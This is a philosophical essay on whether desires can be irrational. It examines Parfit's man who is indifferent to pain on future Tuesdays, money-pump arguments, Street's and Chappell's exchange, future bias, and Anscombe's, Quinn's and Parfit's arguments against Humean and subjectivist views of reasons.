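- He is not mistaken about personal identity. He agrees that the person in pain on Tuesday will be him, just as much as on any other day.
- He is not mistaken about time. He knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, and that its name comes from a religion he has no reason to believe.
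- He has no other belief that might help to justify his indifference. Parfit allows that it can be rational to choose the worse of two pains as a penance, to toughen oneself, to strengthen one's will or to become wiser, but this man has none of these aims.

Parfit criticizes the man's preferences between pains, all of which the man would dislike at the time. He doesn't criticize what the man finds painful, since some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is irrational. Asked why he prefers the agony, the man can say only that it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit answers that this is no reason, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

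The example is meant to reduce the Humean view to absurdity:

1. If the Humean view is right, a pattern of concern is irrational only if it rests on a false belief.
2. The man's indifference does not rest on a false belief.
3. So if the Humean view is right, his indifference is not irrational.
4. His indifference is irrational.
5. Therefore the Humean view is wrong.

The argument is valid, and the second premise is true by stipulation, so a Humean has to reject the fourth. Parfit's remark that the man has no reason for his preference won't persuade someone who thinks that nobody has reasons for their basic preferences, including the preference for mild pain over agony. In *Interview Derek Parfit* (1995), he made a stronger claim, that the greater badness of the agony is itself a reason not to prefer it. This helps to explain why the man seems worse than someone with a harmless whim, who may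 have no reason for it but has no reason against it either. But Humeans also deny that there are reasons of this kind. So the argument will convince only people who are more confident that the man is irrational than that the Humean view is true.

In *Examples of Irrational Desires*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2007) instead calls the preference ad hoc because it treats like cases differently. He thinks a more coherent set of desires would treat Tuesdays like other days. But the man could also treat all days alike by no longer caring about pain on any of them. To say that he should start caring about pain on Tuesdays, we have to assume that future pain is worth caring about.

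### Three ways of being indifferent

Philosophers who discuss the Tuesday man have at least three different people in mind.

In Parfit's own version of the case, the man's preferences change at midnight, so the plans for surgery that he is content with on Monday evening horrify him on Tuesday morning. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell reports Sharon Street's observation that the man is in effect at war with himself, since on Monday he arranges for the pain to fall on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo this. It is almost as if somebody else took over his body for one day a week. This makes our reaction hard to interpret, because we may be objecting to how he treats the person who wakes up on Tuesday, which looks more like cruelty than irrationality.

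Another man, whom Street calls Indy, might be indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays as well as beforehand. He feels detached from the pain while he is having it, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He doesn't dread the pain in advance or regret it afterwards.

A third man feels pain on Tuesdays just as he does on any other day, and all that matters to him is that the day is a Tuesday. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) describes a similar character, Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels no different to him on Mondays. He is also relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. He cares about the day itself, whether it is past, present or future.

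It is harder to imagine someone who is completely indifferent to Tuesday pain that feels as bad as ever. Agony seems to involve strongly wanting the sensation to stop, and a man who strongly wants that is not indifferent. We can avoid this difficulty by supposing that the third man dislikes Tuesday pain as much as anyone does, but dreads pain on the other six days a thousand times more. During an operation on Tuesday he would scream and want it to be over, but he would still think he had chosen the right day, just as people who endure pain for a cause sometimes still think they made the right choice. He isn't strictly indifferent to Tuesday pain, but he makes the same strange choices as someone who is.

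### Paying eleven dollars to end up where he began

Parfit's man is easy to exploit. Suppose he expects a mild pain on Wednesday. On Monday, a dealer offers to replace it with agony on Tuesday for 1 dollar. The man cares about pain on Wednesday but not about pain on a future Tuesday, so he pays. On Tuesday morning, he cares about the agony he faces that afternoon. The dealer now offers to give him back the mild pain on Wednesday instead for 10 dollars, and he pays again. He has lost 11 dollars and still expects the same mild pain on Wednesday.

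As soon as the man has his Wednesday pain back, he would pay the dealer another dollar to exchange it for agony on the following Tuesday. The dealer can collect 11 dollars a week until a Tuesday comes when the man has no money left, and then the man will suffer the agony as well.

Someone who chose the agony and went through with it would suffer more than this man does after the first two trades. But exploitation is distinctive, Podgorski explains, because the victim does worse by their own standards at every stage. On both Monday and Tuesday, the man would rather have the mild pain and keep his 11 dollars than have the same pain and lose them.

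The dealer profits from the Tuesday man only because his preferences change between Monday and Tuesday. They are consistent within each day, whereas the preferences of the woman who paid to swap lids in a circle form a cycle even at a single moment, as in the standard case that Gustafsson describes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

Foresight can therefore protect him. If he knows on Monday that the dealer will return and that he will accept the second offer, he can see that accepting the first would leave him with the same mild pain as refusing it, but 11 dollars poorer, so he will refuse.

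If he isn't sure that the dealer will return, he has to gamble. Suppose he would pay up to 5 dollars on Monday to avoid Wednesday's pain. Accepting the first offer costs him 1 dollar for certain. If the dealer returns, he pays another 10 dollars and is left with a pain that he counts as a loss of 5 dollars. Where *p* is the chance that the dealer returns, he does better to accept only if 1 + 15*p* is less than 5, so *p* must be below 4/15, or about 27 percent. He may still lose, as may anyone who takes a reasonable gamble. Foresight is a less reliable defence for people with cyclic preferences. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a money pump that is meant to work on them even if they foresee it.

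The man could also bind himself in advance by giving his wallet to a friend on Monday, after paying his dollar, with instructions not to return it before Wednesday. The dealer would then make only 1 dollar, and the man would get the agony on Tuesday, as he wanted on Monday. He would no longer be exploited, but he would suffer far more than if the dealer had cheated him out of 11 dollars. This hardly looks like an improvement, which suggests that losing money isn't the main thing wrong with him.

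One can also doubt more generally whether exploitation of this kind shows that someone is irrational. Podgorski reports Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden's suggestion that it does so only if the person controls, at a single time, all the decisions that lead to the loss. The Tuesday man never has this control unless he can bind himself. If he had it on Monday, he would accept the first offer and refuse the second. Ordinary changes in preference can also be exploited. A woman may care most about her career when she is young and most about her family once she has a child. A clever dealer could profit from the change, but few of us would call her irrational.

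Even if the exploitation reveals a fault, the fault is in the combination of the man's attitudes, not in his indifference by itself. Hubin holds that a desire is intrinsically irrational only if its irrationality doesn't depend on anything else, including the person's other desires. The dealer makes money because the man is indifferent on Monday and cares on Tuesday, and losing either attitude would solve the problem.

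On Monday he would want to take a pill that stopped him from minding Tuesday pain even on the day, so that he could not spoil his own plans. He would never want a pill that made him care about future Tuesdays, except as protection against dealers, because even on a Tuesday he does not care about the next one. Becoming more coherent would therefore make him indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays too, much as it might have led the imaginary Caligula to stop caring about his horse.

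The man who cares only about the name of the day can't be exploited this way. On Monday he pays a dollar to swap the mild pain on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday. When the dealer returns, he still prefers the agony on Tuesday, so he refuses the second offer. How much he cares about pain on a given day doesn't depend on what day it is now, as Podgorski says of Garfield.

Most people are easier to exploit than a man with a stable preference for agony on Tuesdays. Someone might prefer ten units of pleasure in two months to five units in one month, but change her mind when the smaller pleasure is about to arrive. She would pay now to swap the smaller pleasure for the larger one, and pay again later to swap back. Podgorski notes evidence that people discount the future in roughly this way. By the standard of exploitability, then, ordinary impatience is a worse fault than his preference.

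### Street's defence

A Humean can therefore say that the stable versions of the Tuesday man are not irrational. Street, a philosopher who thinks that what we have reason to do depends on our own values, argues for this in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She calls people with strange but perfectly consistent values "ideally coherent eccentrics" and claims that they look less obviously irrational once we imagine them in full detail.

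Her detailed example, according to Chappell, is Indy, whose psychology changes in a weekly cycle, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. One day a week, pain doesn't trouble him. He still has the sensation but stays calm, so we might doubt that he suffers in the ordinary sense. When he thinks about an operation coming up on Tuesday, he doesn't expect an ordeal, and afterwards he has nothing to regret.

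Indy's choice now seems sensible. If other people could be that calm for one day a week, they would book their dental appointments for that day. Street is right that our verdict on the Tuesday man depends on details missing from Parfit's short description. If readers blame him because they imagine him screaming on the operating table and cursing his decision, they are thinking of someone whose preferences change at midnight. Their verdict may not apply to a man who never regrets anything.

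### Chappell's reply

Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays in the relevant sense. Indy has an ordinary preference for having his pains when they won't make him suffer, and those times fall on Tuesdays only because of his odd constitution.

To show the difference, Chappell imagines Indy locked in a dungeon with no way of telling what day it is. One day Indy might notice that he no longer minds pain, and infer that it is Tuesday. His indifference doesn't depend on a belief about the date, unlike that of the man who cares about Tuesdays as such. If that man wrongly thought a Tuesday was a Wednesday, he would find its pain as agonizing as any other day's.

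Chappell thinks this last man is the one we need to consider, because a fair test has to keep everything the same except the day. He therefore proposes a choice involving an experience machine, a device that can give a person any experience directly. The options are:

1. On Tuesday, the machine gives him the full experience of intense suffering. It may also make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
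2. On Wednesday, the machine gives him an experience of moderate suffering.

Chappell argues that Street faces a dilemma about what Indy would choose if he had to undergo either intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose Tuesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is perfectly sane, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. The question had never come up because he had never really suffered on one. If he chooses Tuesday, his calm can no longer explain the choice, and he no longer seems reasonable.

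While the man is in the machine, he believes it is Wednesday and would pay a great deal to get out. A dealer could profit from this, but only because the man is wrong about the date. False beliefs can cost anyone money, so the machine does not make his preferences unstable again. He makes his original choice knowing that the suffering will be on a Tuesday and how bad it will be.

The dilemma succeeds against the use of Indy as an example. If he chooses Wednesday, his choice doesn't show whether people who are indifferent to real suffering are rational. The other half of the dilemma is less effective against Street's general position. She can say that a man who chooses intense suffering on Tuesday is coherent and makes no mistake, even though his choice is hard to understand. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever, but this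 gives a Humean who doesn't share the intuition no further reason to give in. Chappell hasn't shown that coherence is not enough for rationality, although Street can no longer rely on the details that made the indifference look sane.

### Judging someone nobody has met

Parfit expected people to object that his example is too bizarre to judge. In reply, he compared it with cruder versions of common attitudes, such as caring only half as much about any pain more than a year away. The comparison helps, but he admitted that nobody has that attitude either.

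It is hard to imagine such an unfamiliar character without adding to the description. One commenter on Chappell's post agreed that the man in his version was irrational, but admitted to filling in details that the story leaves open. Most readers probably imagine that the man feels about agony roughly as they do. Readers care about their future pain on every day of the week, so a Humean can agree that they have strong reasons to avoid it on Tuesdays. If they assume the man has the same reasons, they will think him irrational whether or not the Humean view is true, and their verdict will be weak evidence against it.

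This suspicion is reasonable, but it can't explain the whole reaction. People who hate the taste of a food don't usually think that someone who enjoys it is irrational. They can at least sometimes distinguish an alien taste from a mistake, and the Tuesday man still strikes many of them as making a mistake. So the intuition deserves some weight, though much less than it would if we had met such people and talked to them about their choices.

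Podgorski describes two ways to respond to a stable preference about days of the week. We might conclude that the case against it is weaker than it first seemed, because the best argument against it requires us to reject several popular views about reasons and desires. Or we might be so sure that the preference is irrational that we reject those views, as Parfit did. Podgorski leaves the choice to the reader. Humeans who choose the first response still need other support for the claim that no terminal desire is irrational, and Hume's argument from truth doesn't provide enough.

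The Tuesday man accepts agony to avoid a mild pain, and he does so because of an arbitrary line in the calendar. Those who share Parfit's verdict need to know which of these features they are reacting to, and much of the example's force may come from the agony. A man who cared nothing about future pain on any day would probably seem just as irrational, even though he would draw no line between days. A collector who wanted only lids from jars opened before noon would draw a line at least as arbitrary, but most people would merely find her odd.

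## When a distinction within a desire is arbitrary

Parfit thought the Tuesday man's fault was in the distinction he draws. He described two more imaginary people who draw distinctions of this kind, each with a cruder version of an attitude that many real people share.

### The next year and the nearest mile

One of them has a bias towards the next year. He cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next 12 months, and half as much about everything after that. Suppose he must have either two weeks of pain in 11 months or three weeks of equally intense pain in 13 months. If a week of pain within the year counts as 1, the two weeks count as 2 and the three weeks as only 1.5. So he chooses the three weeks, though he knows that the pain will be just as bad and just as much his. In two months, both ordeals will be less than a year away and will count as 2 and 3, so he will wish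 he had chosen the shorter one.

A dealer could exploit this change of heart, but Parfit objects that the preference behind it is arbitrary. The only reason the man can give for preferring the longer ordeal is that it is more than a year away. It is hard to see how a pain's coming in 53 weeks rather than 52 could be a reason to care half as much about it.

The other man has what Parfit calls Within-a-Mile Altruism. He gives generously when a fire or flood strikes people less than a mile from his home, but he won't help people a mile and a quarter away. He cares far less about the suffering of people beyond the mile; he hasn't adopted the limit as a rule to keep his giving within bounds. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational, though he thinks that caring about nobody may not be irrational. The within-a-mile altruist does more good than a wholly selfish man, so the criticism can't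 be that his concern does too little good.

Many people care more about the near future than the distant future, and more about their own community than about strangers. Parfit thinks it may be defensible to care less about a pain because it is further off, as long as the concern shrinks in proportion to the distance. He imagines two men whose concern instead stays level and then drops at a single point. They care less about some things because of a "purely positional" property that draws an arbitrary line, not because the things themselves differ.

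Parfit's criticism doesn't apply to likings and dislikes, such as hating the sound of squeaking chalk. Hating the sound is part of what makes it unpleasant to hear, so for a woman who hates it, the squeak really is worse than similar sounds. The criticism applies only once we've taken into account how people's likings affect how bad each experience would be for them. If she found the squeak equally horrible in every classroom but dreaded it only in odd-numbered rooms, she would be like Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

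### A principle against arbitrary differences

The philosopher Meghan Sullivan turned this kind of criticism into a general principle in her book *Time Biases* (2018). *Review of Time Biases* (Timmerman 2020) sets out her argument. Her Non-Arbitrariness principle holds that a prudentially rational person's preferences never respond to arbitrary differences. She argues that an event's distance from the present is an arbitrary difference, so it is irrational to be near-biased, for example by preferring a three-hour colonoscopy in 18 months to a two-hour one today. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Preston Greene and Sullivan argue that anyone who rejects near bias should also stop caring whether pleasures and pains are past or future.

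Podgorski follows Sullivan in calling a difference arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. On this definition, the principle allows people to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, because they normally prefer it for its taste, which they enjoy more. Podgorski is right to disagree with Sullivan's view that the principle is an elementary requirement of consistency. Someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason isn't inconsistent, unlike someone whose preferences form a cycle. The principle requires preferences to be justified, which is a requirement of substantive rationality.

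It may also be too demanding. Podgorski reports Lowry and Peterson's proposal that some grounds count neither for nor against a desire, and that people may rationally have desires on such grounds. This seems right for the collector who wants only lids from jars opened before noon. A more modest principle would be only that nobody should accept something worse because of an arbitrary difference. The Tuesday man accepts a worse pain and the next-year man accepts a longer one, but the collector need not accept anything worse, which would explain why she seems merely odd. *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* presents the case against near bias similarly. According to opponents of near bias, preferring a cookie now just because it comes sooner is arbitrary in a way that also lowers the pleasure a person can expect.

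The modest principle is more plausible, but it still assumes that the Tuesday man has a reason to avoid the worse pain, which Humeans deny.

### Green, grue and dain

Rationalists would benefit if they could identify arbitrary differences by their form, without first deciding what matters. Parfit's diagnosis suggests looking for positional properties, but these are often a respectable basis for concern. Podgorski points out that belonging to my child is not an intrinsic feature of a pain, but it doesn't seem irrational for me to care more about that pain than about a stranger's. Looking for sharp lines doesn't work either. A parent's special concern may stop abruptly at her own children without seeming arbitrary, while a man who cared steadily less about people the higher their house numbers would seem arbitrary without drawing a sharp line.

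Another proposal is that goals, like scientific theories, should be simple. The Tuesday man's concern has an exception, so it takes longer to describe than ours. But indifference to all pain would be simpler still, and a mother's devotion to her own children is more complicated than an equal concern for all children.

Simplicity also depends on the words one starts with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this for theories by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before the date.

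Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. Suppose some people grew up with "grue" and a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. They would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

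The Tuesday man can argue the same way. Let "dain" mean pain on any day except Tuesday. He cares equally about all future dain. If his language had no word for pain, he would need a longer phrase to describe our concern, which is for dain and also for whatever feels just like it on Tuesdays. He can also claim to treat like cases alike, since he and his critics disagree about which cases are alike.

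One response to Goodman is that green is a more natural property than grue. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* discusses a view of this kind, connected with David Lewis, on which people can rationally expect unobserved things to be like observed ones if they reason from a natural property and have no evidence that it will mislead them. A rationalist might similarly say that our desires should follow natural properties, and that pain is more natural than dain. But the mass of an electron is about as natural as a property can be, and nobody has to care about it for its own sake. Being my daughter is a much less natural property, and I may care about it a great deal. So the rationalist needs properties that are natural for the purpose of caring, and these are just the properties that matter.

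Even so, some differences may be arbitrary. We can't say what is wrong with "grue" from the form of the hypothesis alone, but nobody concludes from Goodman's puzzle that it is reasonable to expect blue emeralds. Lewis believed that there are basic, substantive facts about what is rational. Humeans who accept such facts about prediction need to explain why there are none about desire. They can answer that people who predict blue emeralds will probably be wrong about emeralds, whereas the Tuesday man isn't wrong about anything.

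### Where reasons run out

Humeans can also object that nobody has a further reason for a terminal desire. A woman takes aspirin because her head hurts, and she wants the pain to stop because of how it feels. If someone asks why she minds feeling like that, she has nothing to add. The Tuesday man also has nothing to add after he says that the agony will be on a Tuesday. If a desire is arbitrary whenever the person can't give a further reason for it, then all our terminal desires are arbitrary.

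Rationalists can answer that making an exception is different from running out of reasons. When the Tuesday man thinks about pain on a Wednesday, he seems to care about it because of how it will feel. Pain on a Tuesday will feel the same, so he is ignoring something he takes seriously on the other six days. This is the most persuasive version of the case against him, but it assumes that he cares about how pain feels on Wednesdays. If he really cares only about dain, he has ignored nothing, and we have to say that he cares about the wrong thing.

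Some philosophers could even accept the Non-Arbitrariness principle and say that someone with a seemingly arbitrary desire satisfies it. Podgorski's example is Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Suppose people have a reason to prefer whatever will better satisfy their desires. Then Garfield's dislike of Monday pain gives him a reason to prefer pain on other days, so the day of the week is no longer arbitrary for him. A preference that justifies itself is somewhat odd, because Garfield can't have formed it for a reason that didn't yet exist. But he might start with a groundless preference and later keep it because satisfying it is good for him. The argument from arbitrariness therefore works only for people who already believe that what is worth wanting doesn't depend in this way on what anyone wants.

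### Whether to prefer pain in the past

We can test the principle on an attitude that most people really have. In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) adapts another of Parfit's cases. You wake in hospital with amnesia, and a nurse says that you either had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people hope they had the long operation yesterday, even though that means four times as much pain in their lives.

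This preference, known as future bias, depends on whether a pain is past or future. If position in time is always an arbitrary difference, almost everyone is irrational. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that philosophers typically reject near bias, but many accept future bias because they think the past and the future differ in some important way. Podgorski doubts that theories of time can provide such a difference. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past exists and the future doesn't, past pain should, if anything, matter more.

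Some critics have looked for arbitrary distinctions within future bias. David Brink observed that people seem to be future-biased about pain but not about disgrace, and about their own pain but not that of people far away. If so, the bias may come from something other than good reasons. But Latham and colleagues report that recent studies found neither asymmetry, though other studies found that people are more future-biased about bad events than about good ones.

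Dougherty's own objections concern what future-biased people do. Podgorski works through a version of Dougherty's 2011 argument. Dolores will have either a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday, with equal chances. She is averse to risk, so before Monday she takes a nasty-tasting pill to narrow the gap between the outcomes. It shortens the Monday operation by ten minutes and lengthens the Wednesday one by ten. On Tuesday, she can't remember whether she has had an operation, and because she is future-biased, she no longer cares about any pain she had on Monday. She takes a second nasty pill, which shortens a Wednesday operation by ten minutes but will cause ten minutes of pain on Wednesday if she has already had the Monday one.

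| | If she has the Monday operation | If she has the Wednesday operation |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 120 minutes of pain | 60 minutes of pain |
| First pill only | 110 | 70 |
| Both pills | 110 + 10 = 120 | 70 − 10 = 60 |

The only result is that she has swallowed two nasty pills. But this argument relies on her risk aversion as well as her future bias, and it faces the same doubts about exploitation as the argument against the Tuesday man.

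Dougherty argued in 2015, without relying on a dealer or a gamble, that rationality requires a steady exchange rate between experiences and other goods. In the example, Victoria cares a fifth as much about past pleasure and pain as about future pleasure and pain. On Friday, she is deciding whether to spend an hour on Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn. Sunbathing is worth 10 units to her. A tidy lawn is worth 15, but the unpleasantness of mowing takes away 10. Mowing is therefore worth a net 5 units, so she chooses to sunbathe. Once the hour is over, the sunbathing is worth only 2 units to her, and the unpleasantness of mowing would have taken away only 2. Mowing would now be worth a net 13 units, so she regrets her choice, though she hasn't changed her mind about the lawn or about how pleasant the sunshine was.

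He admits that some readers find nothing wrong with changes of mind like Victoria's, and his argument shouldn't move them much. We would expect a shifting exchange rate from anyone who cares less about past pleasure, so it is an objection only if caring less was already a mistake. Greene and Sullivan also appeal to regret, and Sullivan's book defends the principle that a well-informed person may choose an option she will never regret over one she will. Timmerman replies that this would allow her to choose five units of good without any pain over eleven units with a moment's pain, just because she would regret the better option while the pain lasted.

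Karhu (2022) defends the bias in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?* He argues that people don't really care when in the history of the world a pain occurs. If you were going to travel to the year 1350 tomorrow and undergo ten hours of agony there, you would dread it, although the agony would be centuries in the past. You care whether it lies ahead in your own life. Karhu therefore looks for a difference in how people are related to their past and future selves. Your future states of mind depend on your present ones, but not the reverse, and he tentatively suggests that self-interested concern likewise runs only from present to future.

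He supports this with two cases. Suppose you learn that tonight something will vaporize you, and that by chance an exact duplicate will then appear in your bed. That seems nearly as bad as dying. Now suppose you learn that you are the duplicate and appeared last night. This is unsettling, but not nearly as bad, even though the break between the two lives is the same.

Karhu also has an argument that doesn't rely on future bias. Surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant the halves into two bodies, producing Lefty and Righty. Before the operation, the man has reason to care about each of them as he would about himself. If this reason applied equally in both directions, Lefty would have the same reason to care about the original man, and so to share the man's concern for Righty. Lefty would then have as much self-interested reason to prevent Righty's pain as his own, which is hard to believe.

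Podgorski accepts that the dependence runs one way but can't see why it should matter. A teacher's beliefs cause her students' beliefs, but this gives her no reason to care more about her students than about her own teachers. Karhu's brain-division argument somewhat supports the claim that self-concern runs in one direction, but it doesn't explain why causing a later state should matter more than being the effect of an earlier one. Even so, Karhu has proposed a difference that might be relevant, and nobody has proposed a comparable one for Tuesdays. He and his critics disagree about whether a particular relation matters, and they can't settle this by noticing that "past" and "future" are positional words.

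### Why the argument doesn't reach jar lids

The woman who saves jar lids makes no such distinction. She wants lids from any jar, on any day of the week and at any distance from her house. A miser who wants money for its own sake makes no such distinction either, nor does someone who wants as many paperclips as possible. If we persuaded the Tuesday man to give up his exception, he would be left with an ordinary concern for his future, but the woman has no exception to give up.

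A rationalist may still argue that the collector's preference for lids over bottle tops is arbitrary because the difference between them gives her no reason to prefer lids. But this objection is about the value of lids, and it would be no weaker if she met Smith's demand for general desires by collecting bottle tops too.

Her desire doesn't get the missing distinction from the factory either, because it isn't about the factory. Critics of future bias often assume that preferences are objectionable if they are sensitive to irrelevant factors. This could mean that the person treats cases differently because of an irrelevant feature of those cases, which is true of the Tuesday man but not of her. It could also mean that an irrelevant event caused the preference. That is true of her, because what a factory once paid for lids has no bearing on whether they are worth having now, but it is also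 true of a man who loves chess because rain once kept him indoors with a chess set.

A rationalist therefore needs a further premise to condemn her desire. Parfit offers a promising one, that it is irrational to want something that is "in no respect worth desiring". This premise concerns the object of the desire, so a rationalist could use it to condemn the miser's desire without condemning the chess player's.

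Even this premise may not show that her desire is irrational. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who, for no reason at all, wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Parfit calls this an excellent whim and denies that it is irrational, because the object of an apparently crazy desire may still have some aesthetic appeal. He thinks that wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor whim. If a roomful of jar lids has even a little of the same appeal as parsley on the moon, then by Parfit's standard her desire isn't irrational either.

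## Whether the object of a desire must give a reason to want it

Parfit could admire the wish for parsley on the moon because he found the idea appealing. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who wants something without any such appeal. He says that he wants a saucer of mud, and when someone asks what for, he answers that he has no purpose for it and just wants it.

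Anscombe thought that if a man said he wanted some mud, a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. It might be a symbol of something, or he might find it delightful, or he might want something to call his own. If he replied that he needn't see anything good in it, because philosophers have taught that people can want anything at all, she thought he would be talking nonsense. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her conclusion that a man must "see what he wants under the aspect of some good." She added that what he has in mind must really be a form of good, though he may be wrong to think that the mud has it. If he believes that mud will soothe his skin, we understand him even if it won't, because soothed skin is good. But if he wants the mud because it is brown, we still don't understand him.

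This tests whether we can understand a desire, not whether there is a reason for it. The lid-saver could pass by saying she likes how the lids shine in a row. If she insists that she just wants them and that there is nothing more to say, she is in the same position as the man with the mud.

### Seeing something good in what one wants

"The guise of the good" is philosophers' name for the claim that people want things only when they see something good in them. Stampe and Oddie hold a version of it, since they think of a desire as a perception in which something appears good. If the claim is true, the lid-saver must see some good in lids, and if lids don't have it, she is making a mistake. Hume's exception for desires that rest on false beliefs might then cover her after all.

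Smith finds it "manifestly implausible" that wanting something for its own sake includes believing that it is desirable, since a person could have either state without the other. A man may be convinced that there is nothing good about another cigarette and still want one. Defenders of the view can reply that the cigarette looks good to him despite his belief. But then Hume's exception for false beliefs wouldn't cover the lid-saver, because a false appearance isn't a false belief.

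People also seem to want some things because they are bad. Anscombe discussed Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good," and suggested that Satan could say evil is good for him because choosing it keeps his will free from submission. This is ingenious, but it suggests that almost anyone could name some good in what they want. The man with the mud could say that wanting it for no reason proves his independence. If such answers are acceptable, the requirement excludes very few desires.

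### The man who turns on radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn considered someone who sees nothing good in what he is drawn to do. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), he imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't turn the radios on to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn couldn't see how this state would give him even a slight reason to turn on a radio, however easy it was to reach.

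This is a problem for anyone who accepts both the most widely held theory of desire and the Humean theory of reasons. If a desire is just a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about, as the first theory holds, the man desires that radios be on. If desires also give reasons, he has a reason to turn them on. Quinn concluded that a bare disposition can't make an action reasonable, and that ordinary desires seem to do so only because people see something good in what they want. Someone with a basic desire to listen to music has a reason to put on a record, but on Quinn's view the reason depends on there being something good about listening to music.

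A Humean can answer that the man's state isn't a desire. People who want something usually enjoy the thought of getting it, notice chances to get it, and feel disappointed when those chances fall through. Suppose the man has all these reactions, so that he daydreams about glowing dials and feels flat in a house without radios. It is then much more natural to say that he has a reason to turn one on, but a rationalist can say that the reason is the pleasure he will get. A Humean like Schroeder could instead say that Quinn's original man does have a reason, but one with so little weight that we might easily mistake it for no reason.

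The mud and radio cases are closer to the lid-saver's case than the Tuesday man's is. Like her, the radio man makes no exception that his critics could ask him to drop. He also doesn't choose agony, so horror at the outcome can't explain our reaction to him. He could also have a history like the lid-saver's. Perhaps a shop once paid him to keep its display radios playing, and he carried on after the shop closed.

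The lid-saver may still differ from Quinn's man, because she would mind losing her lids and may enjoy looking at them. If she had neither these feelings nor any thought that lids are worth having, she would be just like him.

### Parfit's Agony Argument

Quinn's example is an act that nobody seems to have a reason to do, while Parfit's Agony Argument, in *On What Matters*, is about agony, which everybody seems to have a reason to avoid.

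1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony.
2. Someone could know all the relevant facts, deliberate as well as possible, and still have no present desire that avoiding the agony would serve.
3. If subjectivism is true, this person has no reason now to want to avoid the agony.
4. Therefore subjectivism is false.

Parfit counts a view as subjectivist only if it appeals to a person's present desires and aims, or to those they would have now after informed deliberation. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains why Parfit's argument is harder to resist than the complaint that subjectivists can't give everyone a reason to be moral. Many subjectivists will accept that a coherent Caligula has no reason to be kind, but it is much harder to accept that he has no reason to avoid his own agony.

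One objection to the second premise is that nobody can be in agony without desperately wanting it to stop. Parfit agrees, but points out that a person may know they will have this desire next year and not care about it now. Sobel thinks a vivid impression of what the agony would be like would end such indifference in most real cases. He grants, following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that it might not do so in every possible case.

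Parfit thinks agony is bad because it is bad to be in the state of having a sensation that one intensely dislikes. He thinks the sensation isn't bad in itself, and that people have no reason to like or dislike any sensation. So even on Parfit's account, agony is bad only because of an attitude that nobody has a reason to have, and Sobel's reply depends on this.

### Counting future dislikes

Sobel accepts the first premise and denies the third. He argues that disliking something is the kind of attitude that subjectivists have always thought could give reasons. A man in agony therefore has a reason to end it. To explain why he has a reason beforehand, Sobel adds what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if people will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to make it easier to get. The man will have a reason next year to escape the agony, so he has a reason this year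 to prevent it, whether or not he cares about it now.

Sobel compares this principle to the norm of taking the means to one's ends. Both apply to people whatever they want, but neither requires them to want any particular thing. They help people get what they care about, or will care about. A rule that everyone must help strangers in distress would be different, because it might not serve anything a person ever cares about.

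Parfit denies that disliking is a kind of desiring. He argues that people can fulfil a desire but not a dislike, and that they can want something in the future but can dislike only a sensation they are having now. Sobel replies that these differences only distinguish disliking from the desire not to be having a sensation one dislikes, so disliking might still be another sort of desire. Even if it isn't, Sobel thinks subjectivists can treat it as a source of reasons, because the basic dispute is over whether reasons come from what people happen to favour and oppose.

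Parfit objects to counting future attitudes mainly because subjectivists appeal only to present ones. In *Responses*, a set of replies to critics, he discusses a similar proposal by Julia Markovits. He describes a view on which people have reasons to fulfil their future desires even if they don't care about those desires now. He classes this view as objectivism about reasons, combined with the theory that a person's well-being consists partly in getting what they want. Sobel answers that subjectivists should then give up the name "subjectivism" but keep the view, on which all reasons would still come from concerns that nobody has a reason to have.

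Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, argues that the dispute is about more than a name, because the main arguments for subjectivism support only present desires. If it were only about a name, Sobel would have the stronger case. Williams, for example, held that a reason must be able to move a person through sound deliberation. A desire that someone will have in ten years may not move them now, however well they deliberate, so Williams's argument doesn't support counting it. Sobel can reply that sound deliberation includes caring about one's future concerns, but he then needs a reason to include this that doesn't already assume that future concerns count.

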